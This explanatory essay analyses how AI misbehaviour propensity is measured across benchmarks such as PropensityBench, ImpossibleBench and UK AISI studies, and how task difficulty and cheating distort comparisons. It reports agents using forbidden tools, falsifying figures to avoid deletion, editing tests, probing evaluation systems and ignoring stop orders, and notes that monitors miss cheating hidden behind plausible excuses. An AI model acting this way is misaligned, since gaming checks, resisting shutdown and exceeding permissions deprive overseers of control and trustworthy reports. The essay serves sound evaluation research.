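Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash looked equally well behaved without pressure, but Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool more than six times as often under pressure. Testing only without pressure would not have revealed this difference.

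The makers also compared each model's score with its rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation was about 0.10, and they concluded that general capability and propensity are largely separate. With only 12 models, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so the true correlation could be fairly strong in either direction.

It is tempting to attribute the whole rise from 18.6% to 46.9% to pressure. But the score counts a model as failing if it uses the forbidden tool even once, and the runs with pressure give it up to 13 times as many turns in which to do so. Suppose pressure had no effect on GPT-4o, and each of the 13 rounds carried the same 4.7% risk as the first. The constant-risk formula would then predict:

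> 1 − (1 − 0.047)^13 = 47%

GPT-4o's actual score was 46.1%. The near match is probably a coincidence, because the same calculation predicts 25% for o3, which scored 10.5%, and 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 77.8%. The risk probably varies between scenarios, since some are more tempting than others. Still, extra rounds can only raise the score, and the benchmark has no comparison in which the agent gets 13 rounds with neutral reminders instead of pressure.

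More than 90% of GPT-4o's uses of the forbidden tool came immediately after a pressure message, which is some evidence that the messages matter. However, GPT-4o also gave up in about half of the rounds, and each new message effectively prompted it to start again, so a polite request to continue might have had some of the same effect. The evidence that pressure itself has an effect is stronger for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose score is twice what repeated chances alone would predict, although repeated failure of the permitted tool could also have contributed.

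### Would real work offer the same opportunity?

*PropensityBench* lists a forbidden shortcut beside the proper tool and describes it in the instructions, so that a weak model can't look well behaved just because it failed to find the shortcut. Working agents rarely have the shortcut listed for them. More often they have a general-purpose tool such as a command line, and the shortcut is one of thousands of commands they could type. The test therefore creates opportunities that many agents would never have had.

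The benchmark's scores therefore measure how often a model misbehaves when given an unusual kind of opportunity, not how often it will misbehave at work. If such an opportunity arose in one of every 100,000 real runs, a model that took it 46.9% of the time would do so about five times in a million runs. Nobody has measured how often these opportunities arise, and a hundredfold error in that frequency would change the estimated rate of misbehavior more than the difference between the best and worst models in the table.

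One defense of the design is that proper tools do fail in real work. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) asks whether a model will stay on the safe path when its safe approach starts to fail. The benchmark is also meant to apply to future agents with dangerous capabilities that the tested models lack. A developer deciding whether to give an agent a powerful tool needs to know what the agent would do with it, even if no current agent has that tool. That is a good reason to measure the rate per opportunity, but the scenario is still extreme, because the fault is permanent and increasingly senior people demand results.

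*PropensityBench* doesn't measure how much of its effect depends on the permitted tool failing, because it has no version in which that tool works. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests this directly, using seven office tasks in which the agent finds the shortcut, the rules and the obstacles by looking through files. In one, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget is running out. The agent is supposed to scale the service back or request an extension, but it could also move credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

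Ten models attempted each task three times in each of eight versions, for 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Judging from the published differences between versions, about 18 of the 86 cases weren't misbehavior, because the rules permitted the shortcut.

| Change to the task | Change in the shortcut rate, percentage points |
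|---|---|
| Block the official route | +15.7 |
| Permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Make the rule against it vague | +4.8 |
| Say that success is critical | 0.0 |
| Add an existential threat to the critical stakes | −0.5 |
| Make a permitted shortcut useless | −7.6 |

Blocking the official route raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37. When the route was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

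Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that higher stakes made no difference while the official route was open. They never combined high stakes with a blocked route, so this doesn't contradict *PropensityBench*, where the route was always closed. Urgent messages might matter only once an agent is stuck. In their test, capability also affected the results, because an agent needed the skill to get around the obstacle to be counted as taking the shortcut. *PropensityBench*'s one-step tool didn't require that skill.

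In a follow-up with the Gemini models, the experimenters repeated the blocked version of the three tasks with the highest rates. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report the obstacle, and also to 4 of 18 when they were reminded of the policy. *PropensityBench* doesn't give agents an approved way to report an obstacle. An agent can say that it has given up, but it then receives another demand.

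### Changing one feature at a time

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi et al.), the UK AI Security Institute's study of unsanctioned behavior, takes the method much further. In two of its 11 environments, for example, the unsanctioned act requires little skill. In one, an assistant that picks out the Slack messages a chief executive should see can suppress a message that recommends shutting the assistant down. In the other, a spam filter can classify a security alert about AI as junk.

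The experimenters varied 12 features, which they call factors. They labeled six of them strategic, because these affect whether misbehaving would serve an agent that was pursuing goals of its own:

- whether the instructions give the agent a goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want
- whether someone threatens to replace or restrict the agent
- whether a person will review its actions
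- whether the unsanctioned act would work
- whether its written reasoning is supposedly private

The other six include an instruction not to do things people would disapprove of, advice either to act independently or to consult someone, the amount of irrelevant text, and the date. A program set every factor at random for each run. The experimenters collected 628,653 runs from 23 models.

Random choice is what separates one factor from another. Runs with a goal conflict and runs without one contain, on average, the same mix of threats, dates and instructions, so a large difference in behavior between them must come from the conflict. To estimate all the effects together, the experimenters used logistic regression, in which each factor adds to or subtracts from the logarithm of the odds:

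> log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

Here p is the probability of the unsanctioned act, and each c is the effect of one factor at its current setting. The odds are p ÷ (1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, or one to four. The starting value b differs for each combination of model and environment, so that a model that misbehaves often everywhere doesn't distort the estimate for any one factor.

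An odds ratio is the number by which a factor multiplies the odds. A ratio of 1.5 means roughly "one and a half times as often" only when the rate is low. It raises a 2% rate to about 3%, but a 50% rate only to 60% and a 90% rate to 93%. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer this scale because a change from 1% to 5% is much more significant than one from 50% to 54%, though both are four percentage points.

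UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* found that goal instructions and goal conflict each changed the odds of unsanctioned behavior by a factor of roughly 1.5, depending on the group of models. When one of these factors clearly affected a particular model in a particular environment, it increased unsanctioned behavior 92% of the time. Telling the agent to avoid misaligned acts, or to consult people when unsure, also had a comparatively large effect.

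Whether the unsanctioned act would work had little effect. Järviniemi and colleagues treat this as some evidence that the models aren't strongly driven by consequences, though they warn that their scenarios presented this factor more subtly than they presented threats and conflicts. In *Instrumental Choices*, however, making a permitted shortcut useless nearly eliminated its use. This may be because the shortcut's usefulness there concerned the user's assigned task, and agents may care more about finishing a task than about the goals they would have if they were scheming.

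### What the half-and-half split means

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked how much of the explained change in behavior came from strategic factors. They fitted the regression with no factors, with only the strategic factors, with only the others, and with all 12. As an invented example, suppose the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 points, the others alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100. The strategic factors then contribute 60 points if they are added first and 50 if they are added after the others. The average is 55 of the 100 points, so their share is 55%.

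The real share was slightly more than half overall and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. It was probably near half because the strongest influences were divided between the two groups, with goal instructions and goal conflict in one and instructions about conduct in the other. UK AISI calls the exact split somewhat arbitrary, since a different list of factors could have produced a different split.

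The share describes how the rate of unsanctioned acts changed as the factors changed, so it also doesn't mean that half of those acts were part of a strategy. A model could respond to a goal conflict for innocent reasons. In one environment, for example, a user asks the assistant to email an objection to a purchase before time runs out. When the goals conflicted, the Claude 4.5 models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. This counted as unsanctioned because they hadn't done what the user asked, but many users would prefer an assistant that checks.

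The experimenters sorted the models into four groups by capability. The importance of strategic factors did not clearly rise or fall with capability. More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, but this varied a lot between models, and some of the largest effects came from those requests for clarification.

This finding is about how strongly goal conflict affects more capable models, not how often they misbehave. Suppose goal conflict raises an old model's rate from 1% to 1.5% and a new model's from 10% to 14.3%. The odds ratio is the same, so by this measure goal conflict affects both equally, yet the new model misbehaves about ten times as often. The regression assigns that difference to the models' baseline rates, which the trend analysis ignores. The result also doesn't cover Sol or Astra, because the most capable group consisted of models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus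 4.5.

### When one tool changes the answer

The regression assumes that the effects of different factors add up on the log-odds scale. *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly for the tools an agent has. It tested models in four realistic settings where an agent could covertly protect itself, gain resources or preserve its goals. With ordinary instructions, the only model that schemed was Gemini 3 Pro. It falsified the figures in 3 of 100 runs of a setting where it analyzes a budget and finds that the cheapest option is to delete the agent itself.

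The experimenters then added passages of instructions that encourage persistence and independence. Most passages from real products had little effect, but one from the AI browser Comet raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate in the budget setting to 59%, and one from earlier safety tests raised it to 91%. Starting from the Comet version, the experimenters changed other features one at a time.

| Version of the budget setting | Gemini 3 Pro's scheming rate |
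|---|---|
| No added instructions | 3% |
| Comet instructions | 59% |
| Comet instructions, file-editing tool removed | 7% |
| Comet instructions, all tools removed | 63% |
| Comet instructions, no threat of deletion | 3% |
| Comet instructions, agent's analysis is only one of many inputs | 7% |

With 100 runs each, chance can't explain a fall from 59% to 7%, but 59% and 63% are too close to tell apart. Removing the file-editing tool probably didn't take away the agent's only means of deceiving the user, because the agent deceived the user just as often with no tools at all. Hopman and colleagues conclude that the behavior doesn't come from a robust underlying goal.

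Gemini 3 Pro's scheming rate in this setting was therefore 3%, 7%, 59%, 63% or 91%, depending on the choice of instructions and tools. Any one of these figures, quoted as the model's propensity, mostly reflects that choice. A developer can still use a single figure if the test exactly matches the product, but adding or removing a tool later could make it worthless. Reporting the range across plausible versions of the setup is safer, although the lowest rate gives little reassurance about untested versions.

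Having tools made Gemini 3 Pro scheme more, but made Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 scheme less. Even if an evaluator gives all three models the same tools, their ranking may depend on which tools those are.

Changing a single feature can change more than one cause. The experimenters expected less scheming if the user promised to read the spreadsheet later, since the agent would be more likely to get caught. In some versions, however, scheming increased by as much as 25%. The models' reasoning suggested that the mention of a later review drew attention to the chance to edit the spreadsheet first. The promise had therefore changed both the risk of detection and how noticeable the opportunity was. UK AISI raises the same possibility for goal conflict in its own study.

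### The objection from artificial scenarios

Critics say results like these reveal more about the people who write the tests than about the models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that scheming research risks repeating the mistakes of the ape researchers, who attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied on anecdotes and had no strong theory of what they were testing.

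Searching for bad behavior can also produce false explanations of it, as Järviniemi and colleagues describe. Their first environments typically produced no unsanctioned behavior, so they had to modify the environments until some appeared. Suppose an evaluator writes 50 versions of a scenario in which the agent faces a threat, and the true rate of misbehavior is 1% in all of them. With 100 runs of each, the worst version will more likely than not show at least four cases by chance. If the evaluator keeps that version, removes the threat and runs it again, the count will probably fall to about one. The threat would seem to have caused the misbehavior, even though it had no effect.

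Järviniemi and colleagues guarded against this by testing each modification on randomly chosen models and factor settings, instead of only on the combination they thought most likely to cause trouble. This makes the comparison between factors more trustworthy, but not the environments more typical of real work, and the researchers say it's unclear how well their results apply to more natural settings.

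For its Frontier Risk Report, METR "did not put much weight on propensity benchmarks" or on artificial demonstrations of misalignment. It relied more on incidents that were reported publicly or that companies disclosed to it privately, and on agents' cheating on METR's own tasks. It also considered what behavior each company rewards in training and the results of the companies' own attempts to provoke bad behavior. METR says it knows of no cases outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power. In *PropensityBench*, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the forbidden tool in 90.5% of the self-proliferation scenarios.

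Those two findings are compatible if such opportunities are very rare in real work, or if the scenarios provoke behavior that agents wouldn't show elsewhere. METR wanted to know what agents inside four companies might do in early 2026, so it was reasonable to give real cases more weight than a 90.5% rate in a simulation. But incidents come without a count of opportunities, so they are poor evidence of whether one model is more inclined to misbehave than another. METR is also exploring its own propensity evaluations, where the simpler part would be sampling models' behavior with existing tools such as Petri and the harder part is that models recognize tests.

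Researchers have answered the objection partly by making the tests more natural. *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, a 2026 guide by Kroiz, Singh and colleagues, warns that an environment can be contrived in many ways. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues followed its principles, which include making the user's intentions clear and avoiding hints that push the agent towards the bad act. Only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts contained clear signs that the model suspected a test, though a model may not write down its suspicions.

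Researchers can also investigate why an agent did something instead of treating the act as proof of misalignment. *Model Incrimination*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, provides six environments in which models behave worryingly, so that researchers can practice telling malign intent from causes such as confusion. Järviniemi and colleagues focus on changes in the misbehavior rate, which serves a similar purpose and can work even in an artificial scenario.

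Misbehavior becomes rare in more natural tests, which makes models harder to compare. If a model never schemes in 100 runs, its true rate in that setting is probably below 3%. That is enough to rule out the rates Gemini 3 Pro reached with the Comet instructions, but not to rank models that rarely scheme. An evaluator would need about 4,700 runs of each model, all in the same version of the same setting, to have an 80% chance of telling a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate.

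## Comparing models on tasks of matched difficulty

Two models given the same task can have very different reasons to cheat, because one may be able to do it honestly while the other gets stuck. A gap between their cheating rates may then reflect how hard the task was for each model rather than how inclined each is to cheat.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, first noticed this sort of cheating on its Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on freelance jobs. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives the example of an agent that uses an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. An agent that can build the 3D model has no need to do this. The best agent could do only 2.5% of these jobs acceptably a year earlier, and the top models can still do only around a fifth, so agents have had many chances to fake their results.

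Newer models also get harder tasks from both users and testers. Testers need harder tasks because a test that a model nearly always passes can't be used to measure its limit. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs both tasks that a model can solve and tasks that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left its estimated time horizon of 12 hours with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Harder tasks would narrow that interval, but a cheating rate averaged over the new set of tasks would no longer be comparable with one from the old set.

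### A reversed comparison

In this invented example, an old model and a new one each attempt 1,000 tasks.

| | Easy tasks | Cheating on easy tasks | Hard tasks | Cheating on hard tasks | Cheating overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 900 | 1% | 100 | 20% | 2.9% |
| New model | 300 | 0.5% | 700 | 12% | 8.55% |

The old model cheats on 9 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. The new model cheats, on average, on 1.5 easy tasks and 84 hard ones. Its overall rate is almost three times as high, even though it cheats at a lower rate on both easy and hard tasks. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

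The remedy is to apply the same mix of tasks to both models. Epidemiologists do this when they compare death rates in a country with many old people and a country with few. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, the rates become:

> Old model: 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%
>
> New model: 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 12% = 6.25%

Equal shares are an arbitrary choice, and other mixes give very different rates. With the old model's mix, the old model's rate is 2.9% and the new model's is 1.65%. With the new model's mix, they are 14.3% and 8.55%. But the new model's rate is lower with any mix, at 50% to 60% of the old model's, because it is lower in both groups. If it were lower in only one group, reporting the groups separately would be more honest than picking a mix.

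By the same figures, giving the old model the new model's harder tasks would have raised its rate by 11.4 percentage points, from 2.9% to 14.3%. The new model's better conduct reduces that increase by 5.75 points, leaving the observed rise of 5.65 points.

Reweighting corrects for differences in difficulty between groups but not within them. If "hard" means anything that would take a person more than four hours, the old model's hard tasks might mostly take five hours and the new model's forty. Narrower groups would help, but they would soon contain too few tasks to estimate rates precisely. The old model attempted only 100 hard tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for its 20% cheating rate already runs from about 13% to 29%. Splitting those tasks into five groups would leave about four cases of cheating in each.

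### Two meanings of "equally hard"

Sorting tasks into easy and hard requires a definition of difficulty. One option is a fixed measure, usually the time a skilled person needs, so that an eight-hour task counts as equally hard for every model. Another is each model's own chance of success. An evaluator would then compare the models on tasks that each solves honestly in half its attempts, even if the stronger model's tasks are much longer.

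These two methods can rank the same models in opposite orders, as in another invented example:

| Human working time | Old model: honest success | Old model: cheating | New model: honest success | New model: cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 90% | 1% | 99% | 0.3% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 8% | 90% | 2.5% |
| 8 hours | 10% | 20% | 50% | 12% |

The new model cheats less than the old one at every task length, measured by how long the task takes a human. But it cheats more when the models are compared on tasks that are equally hard for them, as measured by each model's own success rate. When each model is given the tasks it solves half the time, the old model cheats in 8% of runs and the new one in 12%. On the tasks each solves 90% of the time, the rates are 1% and 2.5%.

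The runs in which the model didn't succeed honestly show why. The new model cheats in about a quarter of these runs, whatever the length of the task. The old model cheats in 10% of them on the shortest tasks, 16% on the one-hour tasks and 22% on the longest. If models cheat only once they are stuck, the new model is more inclined to cheat when stuck but gets stuck much less often.

A fixed measure of difficulty suits someone with a particular task to delegate. An employer with an eight-hour task should prefer the new model because it is less likely to cheat on that task, and it doesn't matter to the employer whether the reason is skill or disposition. A developer who wants to know whether training has made a model more willing to cheat should match tasks by success rate, because otherwise growing skill could hide a worsening disposition.

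Matching by success rate may also better predict how often agents will cheat after an upgrade. If people always give agents work at the limit of their ability, an upgrade would move them from one-hour tasks, where the old model cheated in 8% of runs, to eight-hour tasks, where the new model cheats in 12%.

Human time is an imperfect guide to what models find hard, since some tasks take people all day only because they involve a lot of typing. Matching by success rate compares the models on different tasks, and the stronger model's tasks will usually take more steps and offer more opportunities to misbehave, which could explain some of the difference between 8% and 12%. For two models of similar ability, an evaluator can combine the two methods by choosing tasks of the same length that both models solve about equally often. This isn't possible for models as far apart in ability as the two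 in the table.

### Item response theory and the ideal band

Psychologists developed item response theory to analyze exams, and it puts both kinds of matching on one scale. Each task has a difficulty b, each test taker has an ability θ, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them:

> P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply that chance changes around this point. METR's time horizon comes from a curve of this kind, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The success rates in the last table also fit the formula if each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty, a one-hour task has difficulty 0, and a is 0.73. The old model's ability is then 0 and the new model's is 3. Matching by human time compares the models at the same b, while matching by success rate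 compares them at the same θ − b.

More ability never hurts in this formula, which makes it a poor fit for propensities. An agent that is too willing to edit tests will cheat, but one that is too reluctant will fail when the user has changed a price and wants the tests updated. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* therefore multiplies two curves together, one that penalizes too little of a trait and one that penalizes too much:

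> P(success) = A × 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − l))) × 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(u − θ)))

Here θ is the model's position on the trait, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the task's "ideal band". The factor A makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. Another adjustment makes the curves steeper for narrow bands, so that the probability stays close to 0.5 at both limits. If u is infinite, so that a model can't have too much of the trait, the formula becomes the ordinary one for ability.

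The width of the band is how much bias a model can have and still get the task right. In the paper's example, a model that prefers red has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. The second task has the wider band, though an unbiased model would get both right.

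The researchers wrote a guide to each of four traits, with levels from −3 to +3, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 use the guides to mark the ideal band of every question. They then tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, o1 and ten models from six families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Each model answered about 250 easy questions per trait, once with no special instructions and once under each of seven prompts that pushed it towards a particular level. The estimate of θ is the value that makes the model's pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.

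For most combinations of model and trait, the estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the prompts. Exceptions included an Nvidia model that hardly responded to prompts about introversion (a correlation of 0.12). So the method can detect a shift in a propensity that someone has deliberately caused.

Predicting behavior on other tasks is a harder test. The researchers collected 360 questions, each with a passage of text, and for half of them the passage didn't contain the answer. A model should say when the answer is missing, but one that tends to overclaim will answer anyway. For each model, a program predicted which questions the model would get right, first from ratings of how much each question demands of 18 capabilities, and then from those ratings plus the one for overclaiming.

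The score for these predictions is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. Adding the propensity raised the average from about 0.68 to 0.69. The researchers also used six existing benchmarks not designed around a trait, including law-school and civil-service exams. On a benchmark the program hadn't trained on, adding three propensities raised the score by 0.019, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. When the program had trained on questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, indistinguishable from chance.

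So propensity added something to capability, but very little. The paper predicts that propensities will matter more in long agent tasks and social situations, but it didn't test this. The prediction seems likely to be right, since an exam question offers few ways to misbehave.

The follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, covers 28 traits, including some closer to misbehavior, such as Machiavellianism and the need for power. It provides questions but no estimates for any model, and its scale is still rough. When GPT-5.1 marked the ideal bands of 8,374 questions without seeing the intended ones, it chose the intended band for only 30.5% of them, although both limits of its band were within one level of the intended limits for 83.2%. A one-level error is fairly large on a seven-level scale.

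### Tasks that no model can do honestly

With an impossible task, researchers don't have to choose between the two kinds of matching, because every model faces the same task and has the same zero chance of succeeding honestly.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written instructions. In one task, the agent has to write a function that counts integers with certain properties. The correct count for one of the test inputs is 2, but the altered test expects 3. The agent's instructions tell it to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test is flawed. Passing is therefore evidence of cheating, so the evaluators don't need a monitor to detect it.

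The benchmark uses 349 software repairs from SWE-bench, often involving several files, and 103 programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench. Each comes in two versions. The "one-off" version changes a single expected answer, while the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one, so that no program could honestly pass both. For the repairs, Zhong and colleagues ran the known correct solution against the altered tests and removed any task where it still passed them.

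GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off repairs but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Neither set can be solved honestly, so tasks with the same chance of honest success can still differ in other ways that affect how often a model cheats.

On the conflicting repairs, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 in 50% and OpenAI's o3 in 49%. The three models look about equally inclined to cheat when they have no acceptable way to stop. But when Zhong and colleagues let agents end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's rate fell to 9% and o3's to 12%, while the rate for Opus 4.1 fell much less. Some of the cheating by OpenAI's models therefore seems to have happened because they had to keep going, as it did with the Gemini models that had no approved way to report an obstacle.

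The wording of the instructions mattered even more. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% under the strictest ones, while o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. A comparison using only loose instructions would have found little difference between the two models.

#### Capability still affects the score

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. These differences can't be attributed to disposition alone. No model could complete the tasks without cheating, but skill still affects the score because the benchmark counts only cheating that passes the tests.

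How much this matters depends on how the models cheat. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, which takes little skill. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. In one case, GPT-5 had to make the same error code equal two different pieces of text, so it built an object that counts as equal to any text. A less capable model might not have thought of that or made it work.

Agents on the benchmark cheated more on the impossible versions of originally easy tasks than on those of originally hard ones, which goes against the usual assumption about difficulty. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand a complicated program even to cheat on it.

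This is compatible with the idea that agents cheat because they are stuck, since every agent in the benchmark was stuck. It also suggests that difficulty has two opposite effects in ordinary work. A harder task makes honest failure more likely, which gives the agent more reason to cheat, but it may also make cheating harder to carry out. The cheating rate could then rise with difficulty up to a point and then fall. Before correcting for difficulty, an evaluator should plot the cheating rate against it instead of assuming that the rate always rises.

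#### Later results

Some impossible tasks have ended up in tests by accident. Such tasks contributed to the Hugging Face incident, and a configuration error made one of AISI's hacking tests impossible. The Decoder reports that a model given the AISI task wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems. A single case can't be used to rank models, but it shows that an impossible task can lead to behavior much worse than editing a test.

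Among tests of more recent models, OpenAI's decoy test comes closest to an impossible set, since Astra hardly ever solved the test's problems honestly. Sol attacked the decoy in more than half of its runs, while Astra never did. This gap is much wider than the one between GPT-5 and o3, but it too was measured in only one kind of situation.

CheatBench, which the Center for AI Safety released in October 2026, covers more companies. According to IT Brew, it gives Grok a cheating probability of 78%, Gemini and DeepSeek 75%, Muse Spark 1.3 39% and Claude Opus 5.5 11%. If Grok and Opus 5.5 were equally likely to cheat when stuck, Grok would have to get stuck about seven times as often to produce that gap. That seems like a large difference for two leading models, so I suspect much of the gap comes from disposition. Each model's honest success rate on the same tasks would help test this.

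AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own tests. It found no clear link between capability and cheating, and attributed the differences between models largely to how each company trains them.

### When cheating distorts the yardstick

Matching models by their chance of success requires knowing how often they succeed honestly, and cheating makes that hard to measure. The clearest case is the evaluation METR (2026) published in June of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate versions of its work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

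METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on what it did with these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

In a hypothetical example, a model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly in three runs, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the horizon is set at 50% success, the task could fall above the model's horizon, exactly on it or below it, depending on how the evaluator treats cheating.

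Counting the cheating runs as failures, which is METR's normal practice, assumes that the model would have failed without cheating, while counting them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded. Discarding them assumes that the model would have done as well in those runs as in the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when the work is going badly. In Sol's case, discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

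METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it thinks Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models, which makes 270 hours hard to believe. The ranking of models also depends on which figure is used. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

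This makes it hard to compare Sol's cheating with another model's on tasks that each solves half the time. If Sol's true horizon were 71 hours but the evaluator used 11.3, the tasks would be too easy for Sol. It would probably get stuck less often, and so look better behaved than it is. Sol would then benefit from having cheated on tasks it could have done. Using 270 hours would have the opposite effect.

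The problem extends beyond Sol. METR reports that some of the apparently successful runs on long tasks by agents in its Frontier Risk Report involved hacking the evaluation or cheating in some other way, and it gives only a minimum for their share. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* reports more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating in its evaluations of models that companies shared for the report, and probably further attempts that failed. Since cheating on long tasks can look like success, it can inflate the part of the curve that determines the horizon of the strongest models.

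Human working time is safer in this respect, because an agent's behavior can't change how long a person took. An evaluator can report the share of runs with cheating at each task length without estimating a horizon. But those shares still depend on how reliably the evaluator detects cheating, which may also vary with difficulty.

Zhong and colleagues tested monitors on transcripts of agents known to have cheated. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the programming puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the more complex repairs. They missed some cases because they accepted the agents' excuses, such as the claim that a change kept the program compatible with older versions. If monitors in real use have the same weakness, recorded cheating rates on complicated tasks are too low, and difficulty has a larger effect than those rates suggest.

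A monitor's recall may also differ between models, which can reverse their ranking. Suppose the rates on hard tasks in the first example, 20% for the old model and 12% for the new one, counted only the cheating that a monitor caught. If it caught 60% of the old model's cheating and 30% of the new one's, the true rates would be 33% and 40%. Evaluators need known cases of cheating to test the monitor on each model at each level of difficulty, and impossible tasks can supply them.

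## How to read the rise in reported incidents

Testers can give every model the same impossible task, but nobody controls what agents face in everyday use. The best-known evidence that agents now misbehave more often in everyday use is *Scheming in the wild*, which counts cases that people posted on X. The study, by Tommy Shaffer Shane, Simon Mylius and Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, found 65 incidents in the first month of its data and 319 in the last. Readers of the study disagree about how much of that rise comes from changes in the agents' behavior.

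### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers wanted evidence that tests can't provide, because agents may behave differently when they recognize a test. They also thought incident databases built on news stories miss most technical cases in which nobody gets hurt. But software developers often post a screenshot when an agent does something alarming. The researchers collected such posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

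| Stage | What happened | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A search found posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting misconduct or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| Screening | A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep borderline ones | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 read each post and its images and gave it a score from 0 to 9, and the researchers kept scores of 5 or more | 895 posts |
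| Removing duplicates | Software and then the researchers merged posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

The last stage made a big difference because 112 of the 895 posts were about a single event, which the study counts as one incident. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents, had deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while she repeatedly told it to stop. The software had also merged six posts about Claude deleting data, but the researchers separated them by hand because they described six different events.

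The study's 698 incidents include "scheming-related" behavior as well as scheming itself. For example, an agent that openly ignores an instruction qualifies. Some incidents involve chatbots rather than agents. In one case, Grok spent months telling users about review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist.

A score of 5 means that the post clearly shows something that looks like misaligned or covert behavior, and an ordinary explanation is less plausible. But the evidence may be partial, the behavior minor, or the source doubtful. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8, and none scored 9.

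In the incident that scored 8, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post attacking him by name. The agent's owner later released the instructions it had been given, which included nothing like this.

Nearly three quarters of the incidents therefore only just qualified. The instructions to Opus 4.6 describe scores of 7 to 9 as those that should reliably indicate trends, but only 30 incidents scored that high, too few to measure monthly growth with any precision. The 182 incidents that scored 6 or more would be enough for a rough check. If they rose as steeply as the full set, the trend wouldn't depend on the borderline cases.

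### How far to trust the scores

The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts. Two experts scored each post, and nine language models then scored all 52 three times. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, with large disagreements counting more than small ones. The two experts agreed with each other at 0.70. Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' consensus at 0.77, the highest of the nine models, so the researchers chose it.

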